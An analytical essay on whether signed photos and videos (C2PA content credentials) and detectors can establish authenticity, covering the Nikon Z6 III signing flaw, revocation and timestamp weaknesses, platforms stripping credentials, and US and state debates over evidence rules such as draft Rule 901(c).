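OpenAI told US judicial authorities on October 15, 2026 that even further technical progress might not produce a scientific method for detecting deepfakes, according to *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026) in the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times (台灣大紀元). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta both warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts, as judges consider changes to the evidence rules.

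OpenAI's warning about the future fits the theory, because nothing guarantees that T will stay high as generators improve. The warning would overstate the problem today, since a detector with the right training can still recognize most videos from some leading generators. Both companies build generators, so they can predict better than most people what the next ones will produce. OpenAI also has an interest in courts turning to watermarks and signed records, because it uses both.

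## How signed recordings can still mislead

A signed photograph can mislead an insurer even if nobody has broken the signature's cryptography. The scene in front of the lens may be false, or the camera may sign a picture it did not take. The insurer's software may accept a certificate it should reject, and a claims handler may think a valid signature proves more than it does.

### Screens and staged scenes

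A driver could back into a wall, photograph the crushed bumper and blame another motorist. No improvement to cameras or certificates would help, because the lie is in the driver's account of the picture.

Someone can also photograph an image on a screen, which a camera has some chance of detecting. The parts of a real bumper lie at different distances from the lens, while everything on a screen lies on one flat surface. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a 3D check that uses this difference to verify that the camera captured a solid subject. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images, so it does not check whether a video was filmed from a screen.

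Depth data also doesn't help when the genuine subject is flat. If the driver photographs a repair bill, it will look flat whether it is real or a fake printed at home. C2PA's security notes mention optical illusions too, where the camera correctly signs what came through the lens but the picture still misleads people.

heise's *Photo news*, a column on a German technology site, argues that photographing a monitor rarely works anyway, because people also consider who took the picture and where. A picture of the US president has little credibility if a stranger took it in a small town, and much more if a well-known agency photographer took it outside the White House. That is a fair point for a newsroom, which often knows its photographers. An insurer usually doesn't know the claimant, and C2PA's basic signature identifies only a device or program.

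### The Nikon Z6 III

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that made the Z6 III its first camera to support its authenticity service. The service follows the C2PA standard and is mainly for media organizations and creators who need people to trust their pictures. Nikon confirmed a serious flaw eight days after the release.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, discovered that one of the Nikon Z6 III's functions would accept a picture taken by a different camera, and that the Z6 III would then sign the result as its own. He didn't need to break the cryptography or extract the private key. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, he then got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy, so it had none of the glare or blur that might give away a photographed screen.

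On September 5, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) published a notice in which Nikon suspended the service and apologized. New users could no longer get certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, at which point it lost the certificate.

Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. It warned that their pictures' credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials too, because the flaw had existed since the launch and Nikon could not pick a date before which all the signatures were safe.

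Public checking tools still accepted Horshack's pictures. The tools' software could check whether a maker had revoked a certificate, but PetaPixel reports that it didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed, as they should have. He asked the developers of one tool to turn the check on for everyone. Nikon could not do this itself because other organizations run the tools.

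*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how two tools assessed a falsely signed Nikon Z6 III picture more than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. (The paper dates the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel had reported it in September.) C2PA updated its standard in April 2026 and still did not require tools to check whether a certificate had been revoked.

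Nikon has not fixed the Z6 III, as far as its public record shows. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) described the authenticity service as still disabled on August 25, 2026. Nikon updated the camera's firmware again on October 14, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covers lenses, exposure and menu names and includes none to signing.

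According to the heise column, the case did little damage because hardly anyone was using the credentials yet. That seems likely, although a fraudster who found the flaw first would have had no reason to disclose it.

### What secure hardware would have changed

Tamper reports from Android and iOS phones might not expose a flaw like Nikon's, because Nikon's own program signed the wrong pictures. Signing at the sensor, as Apple's Reference Image mode does, should prevent this kind of failure. A picture from another camera would lack the sensor's signature, so the phone would have no valid signature to pass on.

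Secure hardware is more useful against theft. C2PA's notes describe attackers who break into a signing service to steal a signing key, or who steal the device that holds it. A thief with a copy of the key can sign any number of fakes without a camera. If the key can't leave its chip, the thief has to steal the device and sign each fake with it.

A signature may also fail to cover something the insurer cares about. The C2PA standard lets a device exclude parts of a file from protection, partly so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone excludes the GPS position. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a signed Pixel photograph, and a checking tool that C2PA had certified displayed the false location without a warning. A driver could use the same weakness to make a photograph of a damaged car appear to have been taken at the junction named in the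 claim.

Leaving a recording's location outside the signature is as much a privacy choice as a mistake, since a person fleeing a violent partner has good reason to remove it. Golaszewski and colleagues say that additional signatures would let people remove the location without leaving that part of the file open to other changes. An insurer that relies on recorded locations should check which ones the signature covers.

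### Checking whether a certificate is still good

A checking tool can query a certificate's issuer to find out whether the certificate has been revoked, but the issuer then learns that someone is looking at a picture from a particular device. C2PA made the query optional for this reason. A tool could instead download the issuer's whole list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but C2PA forbids this. Golaszewski and colleagues consider that a mistake, because downloading the list protects privacy better than querying the issuer.

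Another option in C2PA's notes is for the device to obtain proof, when it signs, that its certificate is in good standing, so the insurer doesn't have to ask anyone. But the proof can't reflect a problem discovered later, and Nikon's certificates were in good standing when the camera signed the pug image.

Timestamps are meant to limit the damage from a revocation. Suppose a thief steals a camera maker's key on March 10, and the maker revokes the certificate from that date. Photographs timestamped in February remain valid, but a fake signed in April isn't, because an honest timestamp service won't give it a February timestamp. This works only if the maker knows when the theft happened. If it isn't sure, it can choose an earlier date and invalidate some genuine photographs, or a later one and let some fakes through.

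Golaszewski and colleagues found a more basic weakness by modeling the standard mathematically and testing what an attacker could do within its rules. The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature, and the tools show the new date without warning that it may not be the original.

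Replacing the timestamp could make last year's photograph of a dent look new, so a timestamp alone protects the insurer against recycled claims less than it first appears to. A replacement could also cause a genuine photograph to be rejected. If somebody gave the genuine February photograph an April timestamp, it would seem to date from after the theft, and a careful tool would reject it.

Golaszewski and colleagues recommend putting evidence of the time inside the signed data. Apple's design already does part of this by including a time token that the phone received before taking the picture. If somebody replaced only the later token, the possible time of the picture would span several months instead of a few minutes, and a claims handler could ask why.

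### Trust lists and certified products

A signature can be mathematically valid even if nobody has vetted its issuer. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, examined the records that 19 AI video models attached to their clips. xAI's Grok signed each clip with a certificate from an authority created just for that clip. Anyone can create such an authority, so the signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it came from xAI.

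C2PA's trust list solves this problem if the insurer's software checks it, but an issuer's absence from the list is weak evidence of fraud. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a survey by a standards body for the news industry, notes that unlisted issuers are often legitimate. The list also can't help if a listed authority is tricked into giving a certificate to the wrong customer, which C2PA's notes count as a threat.

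Golaszewski and colleagues sharply criticize C2PA's conformance program, which certifies products. They say C2PA relies largely on what companies report about themselves, doesn't examine the products or their source code, and sets no security requirements for the tools that check recordings. Young and colleagues are more positive, citing the program's security levels for signing certificates.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Golaszewski and colleagues analyzed version 0.1 of the program, and much of their criticism concerns the tools that read credentials, while the security levels apply to the devices and programs that sign. A high level should make theft or tampering harder, but it would not guarantee that a tool checks for revocation, and each firmware update would still need testing for flaws like Nikon's. The heise column proposes that camera makers test one another's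 firmware before release, even if this delays a launch.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their team includes an employee of the US National Security Agency and the forensics specialist Neal Krawetz, who seems to have led the campaign against C2PA, according to a blog post by Sean Goedecke. Other people can repeat the tests on the same files, so Krawetz's views are no reason to dismiss the findings. The team also reports that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of its suggestions.

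The conclusion is persuasive for anyone who plans to upload a file to a public website and accept the result. But an insurer that runs its own software can require a revocation check, accept only a few issuers, and ignore locations and dates that the signature doesn't protect. A small newsroom may have nobody who can set this up.

### Reading too much into a badge

Even if the software works perfectly, it will usually show the result as a small badge or a line of text. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues found that such labels increase trust in digital news platforms (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*). The extra trust is reasonable when the pictures are genuine, but readers can't tell from a badge whether the camera was sound or faulty, so a falsely signed picture could gain trust too.

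*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a badge does not mean the signed statements are true. Golaszewski and colleagues blame some of the confusion on C2PA's supporters, whose promotional material and public statements have at times overstated what the technology can do.

An attacker can also use credentials to discredit a genuine picture. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for adding or altering provenance information so that an authentic photograph appears synthetic, or a synthetic one appears authentic. If someone labelled the driver's real photograph as AI-generated in its provenance record, a hurried claims handler might reject it without examining the bumper.

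*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends looking for contradictions between a file's contents and its signed history. If a photograph has both a valid camera signature and an AI company's hidden watermark, one of the two is misleading, and the claims handler has a specific reason to ask for the phone. It would also help if tools showed the basis for their results, since "signed by this model of camera, revocation not checked" is much harder to mistake for proof than a green tick.

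### Genuine files that lose their credentials

Genuine recordings that lack credentials are far more common than the authenticated-looking fakes discussed so far, because ordinary software removes credentials from honest people's files.

In October 2025, reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), none of the platforms kept the credentials on the video or let users see them. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to open. Several of the companies had helped develop or promote the Content Credentials standard. The test covered only one video in one month.

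Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploading the output of ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labeled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and commonly stripped the signals afterward. A platform can therefore use a credential to label a file and still pass the file on without the credential. The viewer benefits from the label, but an insurer or a court that later downloads the file has no credential to check.

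Labeling rates shouldn't be confused with survival rates, because generators are responsible for some of the missing labels. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator's March 2026 audit, found that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of the AI content posted to them, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Meta, for example, did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its own AI service, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

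There is less evidence about private messages. Goedecke writes that sending a picture as a Facebook message removes its manifest. He also points out that a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which becomes expensive for a company that stores billions of files. If a driver sends the bumper photograph to a relative, who forwards it to the insurer, the photograph may easily lose its signature without the driver knowing it had one.

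Moving a signed video into a new file wrapper can remove its manifest, even if the pictures aren't compressed again. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* reports that signed clips from several companies could not be verified after this step, although the researchers tested at most three clips per company for each kind of processing.

News websites, where signed photographs would be most valuable, have almost none. IPTC checked 6,845 images up to July 2026 and found C2PA manifests on 15, or 0.22%. Thirteen were valid. Of the other two, one image had changed after signing, which IPTC says usually happens when a delivery network compresses an image, and the other had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site. The signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva, with no camera or phone maker among them. These numbers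 don't show how many credentials survive publication, because most of the images probably never had any.

A signed file can fail verification after its credential expires, even if nobody has altered it. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state that checking tools accepted in January 2025 and rejected a year later. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts 12 months won't cover the whole period in which a dispute could arise. A timestamp should prevent this, but the standard makes timestamps optional.

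An institution learns almost nothing from a file's lack of credentials. The file could be a fake, a photograph from an older phone, or a signed original that lost its credentials when sent through a messaging app. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* says that missing credentials "leave origin unresolved". The insurer can sometimes resolve the question by asking the driver to upload the original directly from the phone, if the driver still has it.

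### A false signature compared with a missed fake

People who favor detection can point out that a false signature does more harm than a detector's mistake. When a detector misses a faked photograph of a bumper, the insurer treats it like any other photograph, and the claims handler may still notice something odd. A false signature gives the insurer a reason to believe the photograph. If the insurer pays signed claims faster and runs its detector only on the rest, it also loses the chance to catch the fake that way. A flaw in one camera becomes more valuable to fraudsters as people trust signatures more.

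Supporters of signing reasonably reply that somebody can find a specific signing flaw and fix it. Nikon confirmed the Z6 III problem eight days after launch and stopped issuing certificates almost immediately. After that, a fraudster needed a camera that already had a certificate and had to keep it from connecting to Nikon's cloud. By contrast, if a detector is weak on a new generator, anyone with access to that generator can exploit the weakness, and retraining may only partly fix it.

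A signing failure is also easier to trace than a detector's mistake. Every picture signed by a Z6 III identifies the certificate used to sign it, so an insurer that had kept its original files could search for those pictures after Nikon's warning and reopen the affected claims. Fakes that a detector missed have no such mark. The insurer could rerun an improved detector on its old files, but it would get new false alarms along with any fakes it found.

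This reply is weak because it takes time for everyone to act on a maker's warning. Nikon suspended its service within days, but a leading public tool still accepted a false signature months after the revocation. The response began only because Horshack disclosed what he had found. Institutions already expect the kind of errors detectors make, but a claims handler has little reason to question a valid signature until somebody announces a flaw.

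An insurer can reduce the harm by running its detector on signed photographs too, and by treating any warning as a reason to ask questions rather than to refuse the claim. This loses some of the time saved by trusting signatures, but a flaw in one camera would no longer be enough for a fake to be accepted.

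## Who must prove that a recording is real

Suppose the man who was hit in the fight outside the bar sues the man he blames, and his main evidence is the bystander's phone video. The defendant says the video is a deepfake. It has no signature, two detectors disagree about it, and the bystander sold the phone months ago. If the judge still can't tell whether the video is real after hearing everyone, whoever has the burden of proof loses.

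The court could admit the video unless the defendant proves it fake. He may find that almost impossible even if he is right, because he never had the phone. The court could instead ask him for some evidence of fakery and, if he has any, make the claimant prove that the video is real. A stricter court could make the claimant prove this even when nobody has given a reason for doubt. Or the court could presume that an authenticated record is genuine until somebody shows otherwise. That presumption wouldn't apply to the bystander's video, but it might apply to the bar's own footage if the security camera signed it.

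Existing federal law comes closest to putting the burden on the defendant. The claimant must first present evidence, but only enough for a reasonable jury to find the video authentic, and the bystander's testimony would normally be sufficient. The defendant then has to persuade the jury not to believe the video.

Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose parties dispute 1,000 recordings, of which 100 are fake. If opponents have to prove fakery, they succeed against 20 of the fakes and, by mistake, against 2 genuine recordings. They can produce at least some evidence of fakery against 40 fakes and 20 genuine recordings. Whenever proponents have to prove authenticity, they succeed with 80% of genuine recordings and 20% of fakes.

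| Rule | Fakes admitted | Genuine recordings excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent must prove the recording fake | 80 | 2 |
| The opponent must show grounds, then the proponent must prove it real | 68 | 4 |
| The proponent must always prove it real | 20 | 180 |

If the proponent must always prove authenticity, the court excludes most of the fakes but also 180 genuine recordings, some of them from people who lost a phone or couldn't pay an expert. If only 10 of the 1,000 recordings were fake, the same rule would exclude 198 genuine recordings to stop 8 fakes.

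The table also doesn't account for how each rule would change people's behavior. If a party could force the other side to hire an expert just by calling a recording a deepfake, many more parties would do so.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The US federal draft requires evidence from both sides. Under Rule 901(c)(1) (printed in full in Furman), a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" before the court will look into the claim. Under 901(c)(2), the item is then admissible only if the party offering it shows the court that it is "more likely than not authentic". The other provisions extend the rule to records that normally need no witness, define generative AI, and require reasonable notice before trial unless the judge orders otherwise.

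In the bar fight case, the defendant couldn't start an inquiry by pointing out that deepfakes are easy to make. He might succeed with an expert who found that the video's metadata listed an editing program and that the shadows moved the wrong way. The claimant would then have to persuade the judge that the video is real, perhaps with the bystander's backups or the footage from across the street.

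The proponent's burden under proposed Rule 901(c) is heavier than the ordinary one for authenticity, but it is the normal burden for most other questions about admissibility. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that judges should settle such questions by a preponderance of the evidence. The committee has separately proposed writing that standard into Rule 104(a), except where another rule provides otherwise. Rule 901(a) does provide otherwise, so authenticity would presumably remain an exception unless 901(c) or a similar rule took effect.

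The draft would change the result in fewer cases than its wording suggests. If the defendant's evidence is so weak that no reasonable person could find fabrication, the ordinary standard still applies. If that evidence is so strong that no reasonable jury could find the video genuine, the judge can already exclude the video. The draft changes the result only when a reasonable person could decide either way and the judge decides against the video. For example, a judge who thought the video 40% likely to be genuine would let the jury see it today but would have to exclude it under the draft.

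In a memo in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra defends the heavier burden on the ground that anyone can now make a deepfake and jurors struggle to spot one. He expects judges to do better, partly because they are "repeat players" who will see many of these disputes. Judges will take a long time to gain that experience. Those who answered the Federal Judicial Center's survey had seen 24 to 28 challenges in total over two years, or roughly one for every 70 years on the bench. Judges also rarely find out whether they were right, and legal training did not help the people that Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tested.

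A better argument for giving the decision to a judge is that the judge can hear from experts, read reports about the device and exclude the video before any juror has watched it. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, pointed out at its May 2026 meeting that jurors find it hard to disregard a recording once they have seen it. If the judge admitted the video, the opponent could still argue to the jury that it was fake. Furman compared this to a disputed confession, where the judge first decides whether the police coerced it and, if it is admitted, the defendant can still tell the jury that they did.

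The draft's official note adds that a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough to meet the higher standard, because such a witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine. This reasoning is convincing for a witness who only recognizes a face or a voice, but much less so for the bystander. He could lie, or the file could have changed since, but he would know whether he had stood outside the bar and filmed it. A judge applying the draft could therefore use Pfefferkorn's test and ask whether the witness was at the scene.

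### How much evidence the opponent needs

At the May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how an opponent could ever produce enough evidence to shift the burden if generative AI can make fakes that nobody can detect. Capra acknowledged the difficulty and suggested that the opponent could rely on signs outside the picture, such as where on a particular device the item came from or whether it sits among other genuine files.

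Those signs are useful only to someone who can inspect the device. The defendant in *United States v. Martinez* asked to inspect the equipment behind the wiretap recordings, and the judge refused. Under the draft, a defendant in that position might never be able to make the government prove the recordings are real, however good the reasons for suspicion. A court that adopted the draft should therefore be more willing to order an inspection when the opponent has a specific, even if modest, reason to ask for one, so that the opponent doesn't need evidence of fakery to get the inspection that could reveal it.

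Furman had the opposite worry, that the opponent's task might be too easy. A defendant could sign an affidavit that he isn't the person in the video. Capra answered that the judge would have to find the affidavit sufficient and that a bare claim of fakery would not be enough. But a man who swears that he was at home that night has offered more than a bare claim, and a reasonable person could believe him. Accepting such affidavits would let almost anyone who is willing to swear to one shift the burden, while rejecting them could leave an innocent person who has no expert with nothing else to offer.

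The draft leaves this to individual judges, who seem likely to disagree, as they did in the survey. A sensible reading would count an affidavit that makes checkable claims, such as where the person was and who was with him, but not one that says only "that isn't me".

The Justice Department also worried that a defendant could challenge a recording as fake in the middle of a trial, and the government would have to stop and find an expert. Criminal defendants don't like to reveal their strategy before trial, and Shapiro predicted that judges would routinely excuse them from giving notice. Capra replied that the government would need only its usual evidence of authenticity unless the defendant had first produced actual evidence that the recording was fake.

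Another committee member imagined the reverse, in which the defense plays a deepfake that incriminates a prosecution witness, and the government learns of the video only then. Capra thought the draft would protect the government better than existing law does in that situation, because once the government showed grounds for doubt, the defense would have to prove the video authentic. But the government would need time to find those grounds, so a judge should probably allow a short break before the jury sees an undisclosed video.

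### Generative AI or any kind of fake

To use the draft rule, an opponent has to show that the item was fabricated with generative AI. A recording spliced together with ordinary editing software would stay under the lower standard. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee above Furman's, asked why the burden should depend on the tool.

Furman argued that AI fakes are very easy to make and very hard to detect, and that fake video and audio are unusually persuasive. Other members weren't convinced. One pointed out that courts have long dealt with forgeries and that parties have had to call handwriting experts to answer claims of forged signatures.

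The committee chose the narrower term "generative artificial intelligence" over "artificial intelligence" partly because of a report by Rebecca Delfino, a law professor. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules papers quote her concern that the broader term would also cover honest improvements. A party might challenge real security camera footage because AI had sharpened it, or a transcript because speech recognition software had produced it. Capra accepts that her wording may miss some fakes but expects ordinary detection tools to catch more of those.

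Delfino is right that sharpening a picture shouldn't make its owner prove everything from scratch. But an opponent often can't tell which program made a fake. In *Mendones*, the phone's model showed that the plaintiffs' explanation was false, but not what had produced the video. If the bar fight defendant can show that somebody inserted his face, it would be odd for his rights to depend on whether the forger used a neural network or did the work by hand.

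Furman suggested that the rule cover every claim of fakery, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra was reluctant because that would change settled law in other areas, such as the authentication of social media posts. A rule limited to fabricated images, video and audio, however they were made, might meet both concerns. But it would leave out forged letters and text messages, which the committee's draft covers when they are made with generative AI.

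### Weighing the harm of a fake

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science researcher, have proposed a different test. *The End of Reality?* (2025), from NAPCO, an association of US court leaders, quotes part of it. The opponent must again first show that a jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated the evidence. The proponent must then show that the item's "probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the opponent.

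Probative value is how much a piece of evidence helps to prove something, and prejudice is the unfair harm it could do. Judges already weigh the two under Rule 403, but that rule favors admission, because a judge can exclude evidence only if the risk of prejudice and similar problems substantially outweighs its probative value. Once the opponent had shown grounds for suspicion, Grimm and Grossman would stop favoring admission and make the party offering the evidence justify admitting it.

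Suppose the judge thinks the bar fight video is 60% likely to be genuine. Under draft Rule 901(c), the judge would admit it. Under Grimm and Grossman's test, the judge could still exclude it, because there is a 40% chance that it is fake and a fake would probably decide the case. Their test would also allow the judge to admit a more doubtful video on a minor point, such as whether the bar's sign was lit.

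Considering the potential harm lets a judge give the same doubt more weight when a case depends on one recording. But the most important recordings tend to have both the most value and the most potential for harm. A judge has no common unit for comparing the two, so two careful judges could reach opposite results on the same video. Asking whether a recording is "more likely than not authentic" is a cruder test, but it is easier to apply and to review on appeal.

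### Matter of M.S.

While the federal committee was debating its draft, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case in which a party had offered videos that seemed to show an adult having sex with a child. On February 17, 2026, the court held by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated the videos.

Capra's memo quotes from the majority opinion and both dissents. The videos showed furniture and other details that were in the room, which a traditional court might have treated as strong evidence that the videos were authentic. The majority said this was not enough. Somebody making a deepfake often starts with genuine pictures of a real place and real people and changes only the part that matters, so a fake is also likely to have an accurate background. The majority called matching such details "a more suspect form of authentication"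 now that deepfakes are common. It also pointed to the technical skills of somebody who had held the videos.

Judge Singas, dissenting, thought the majority had in effect required expert testimony whenever a litigant "cries 'deepfake'", even without evidence. She contrasted this with draft Rule 901(c), which would have required the opponent to present evidence first. She also cited *Mooney v. State*, a 2024 Maryland decision in which the court held that a proponent doesn't have to rule out every possibility that an item is false. In her view, the New York majority had relied on little more than a guess that a technically skilled man might have made a deepfake.

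Judge Troutman asked in dissent what a proponent is supposed to do if matching details no longer authenticate a video. If the opponent can also dispute the video without any evidence, the proponent has to disprove an unsupported accusation. This is a particular problem for recordings of abuse inside a home, where the only witnesses may be the child and the person accused.

The majority makes a good point that a correct sofa in the background is weak evidence when a forger could have photographed the sofa. But the judge or jury could simply give that evidence less weight and consider it alongside everything else known about the video. Singas's picture of a litigant who merely cries "deepfake" is a little unfair to the majority, which had a specific reason for concern because somebody with the skills to alter the files had possessed them. It is still a fair warning about later cases. Plenty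 of people are good with computers, and if having a file and knowing how to edit it are enough, opponents will be able to challenge many genuine recordings.

### Amyda and Burnley

The Iowa appeal court in *State v. Amyda*, by contrast, rejected a defendant's unsupported claim that a video was a deepfake. The court accepted the circumstantial evidence for the video, noted that nothing about it suggested it was artificially created, and said that "bare conjecture" could not raise a genuine question about authenticity.

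Draft Rule 901(c) would have led to the same result in *Amyda*, because the defendant had no evidence to offer. Capra concedes that this counts against the draft, since the court reached the right answer without it. But *Amyda* doesn't show what an Iowa court would do if the defendant had evidence. Under the ordinary standard, the circumstantial evidence that the video was real might still be enough to put it before the jury, even if the defendant's expert was more convincing.

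*Burnley v. Valentin*, a case about a settlement agreement, comes closer to that situation. The judge accepted the disputed phone recording because a witness recognized the defendant's voice. This applied the existing rule correctly but was a poor way to find out whether the recording was real.

Capra told the committee that the draft would change the results in both *M.S.* and *Burnley*. This seems right for *M.S.*, unless a New York judge counted the holder's technical skill as evidence of fabrication. It is less certain for *Burnley*. If the defendant had only his own sworn denial, a strict judge could say that he had not produced enough evidence to trigger the higher standard, and the result would not change.

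The three cases show that courts differ. The same unsupported accusation could keep a video out of evidence in New York and have no effect on its admission in Iowa. This inconsistency is the best argument for having some written rule, even for people who would prefer a different one from the federal draft.

### Why the federal draft stalled

The committee has been studying deepfakes since 2023. In 2025, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, it decided against seeking public comment on Rule 901(c) but kept the text ready in case problems arose. On May 7, 2026, it again declined to publish the text, Mondaq reports.

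The main objection was that there were too few cases. One member said that offering a deepfake as evidence is a crime, which discourages most litigants from trying it, and that the committee could write a better rule once it had real examples. Shapiro thought a special rule might encourage people to raise deepfake claims, delaying trials and forcing the government to hire experts. She also doubted that judges would be much better than jurors at identifying hard-to-detect fakes.

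Rene Valladares, the committee's federal public defender, wanted to publish. Several outside groups did too, although the committee had asked them only about its draft rule on openly AI-generated evidence. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, warned that somebody could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene. A narrow majority of the surveyed judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge also favored an amendment.

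Capra's strongest argument was that waiting another year to publish the draft would push the earliest date it could take effect from December 1, 2028, to late 2029. The committee could have published it that summer and still withdrawn it after a year of comments if deepfakes had turned out to be rare.

Keeping a finished draft in reserve saves only the time it takes to write the rule. Furman describes the aim as having a rule that is "ready to go without delay" when the committee decides it needs one, but the committee would still have to publish the draft and consider the comments. Other judicial bodies, the Supreme Court and Congress would then review it. If deepfakes became common in one year, federal judges could easily spend the next two or three without the rule.

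The committee instead arranged a symposium for October 2026 with AI experts and trial lawyers. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, describes the symposium's purpose as deciding whether the two draft AI rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. OpenAI and Meta gave their warnings about deepfakes in court that month.

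The symposium does not seem to have revived the project. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid complaints about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Rule 901(c) remains a working draft.

Individual courts could fill the gap, but federal judges have limited room to. One committee member asked whether judges could adopt the same burden-shifting approach without an amendment. Another replied that the existing rules require only enough evidence for a jury to find an item authentic, so a judge who demanded more would be going beyond them. The Eastern District of Virginia, where *Burnley* arose, is unlikely to adopt uniform AI rules before the federal judiciary does, according to Mondaq. State courts have more freedom, as *M.S.* shows, and Singas's dissent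 has already brought the federal text to the attention of New York's judges.

### Presuming that a record is genuine

Courts have long accepted some records without a witness to authenticate them. Under Rule 902, for example, a public document with a government's seal and signature is self-authenticating, so the party offering it doesn't have to call the clerk who stamped it. The other side can still argue to the jury that the document is forged. Supporters of digitally signed recordings want a similar rule for video, so that an honest person whose recording has a valid signature wouldn't need an expert every time someone called it a deepfake.

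Presumptions vary in how much they help the proponent. In US federal civil cases, Rule 301 normally requires the opponent to produce some evidence against the presumed fact but does not shift the burden of persuasion. A stronger presumption would require the opponent to persuade the judge that the fact is false.

Suppose the bar's security camera signed its footage of the fight, and the camera's maker has since revoked the certificate because of a flaw. Under the weaker presumption, the defendant can point to the revocation, and the claimant must then find other evidence that the footage is real. Under the stronger presumption, the defendant must show that somebody used the flaw to fake this footage. He is unlikely to manage that, because the bar has the camera and the maker has the details of the flaw. The Nikon case is a good reason to prefer the weaker presumption.

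The committee has faced the same problem with paper records. It wants to add federally recognized Indian tribes to the governments whose records are self-authenticating when they bear an official seal. The tribes that responded supported the change, which would save tribal officials from traveling long distances to authenticate documents. The federal defender cast the only vote against recommending it for public comment. According to Furman, the defenders argued that record-keeping might not be uniform among tribes and that most tribes don't generally open their records to outsiders. Whether or not the defenders were right about tribal records, their concern applies to cameras, because a presumption of authenticity is fairer when the person it is used against can find out whether the record-keeper made a mistake.

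Any presumption for signed recordings should also cover only what the signature establishes. It could cover the fact that a certain device signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. It shouldn't cover an unsigned location, or the bar's claim that the man in the picture threw the first punch. The presumption in the Canada Evidence Act, which Friedman criticized, goes wrong in a similar way when people treat a working storage system as a reason to believe what it stores.

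Draft Rule 901(c) would leave self-authentication in place until an opponent produced evidence of AI fabrication. The proponent would then have to meet the higher standard, even with a proper certificate. In practice this would be close to the weaker presumption, and it seems reasonable to treat signed recordings the same way.

Ontario is considering the opposite presumption. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee has proposed presuming evidence inadmissible once the court finds that it is AI-generated and that nobody disclosed this. The committee has sent its draft to the attorney general, and its chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected revised text in November.

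The Ontario presumption applies only after somebody has established that AI made the video, which is the hardest question, so it doesn't help a judge who can't tell. Its main effect is to reward disclosure. A party who admits using AI may have to identify the system and explain its inputs and reliability, while a party who hides it risks having the evidence excluded. That seems a fair penalty for a fabricated video, but it would be harsh on somebody who didn't know their phone had automatically enhanced a video with AI. The final text therefore needs an exception for innocent mistakes, or at least a way to rebut the presumption in those cases.

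### Making lawyers check first

A court can reduce the number of these disputes by putting a duty on the lawyer who offers a recording. American lawyers already risk their careers if they knowingly offer false evidence. But it is hard to prove that a lawyer knew a recording was fake, and a lawyer who asks no questions may never find out. An article in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules mentions a proposal to change the ethics rules to give lawyers a heightened duty not to offer deepfakes.

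Such a duty would be most useful if it required specific steps. Before offering the bystander's video, the claimant's lawyer could ask who filmed it, get the original file and tell the bystander to keep the phone. These steps don't require an expert, and they are easier in the first week than two years later at trial. A lawyer who had taken them would also be better prepared if the defendant challenged the video.

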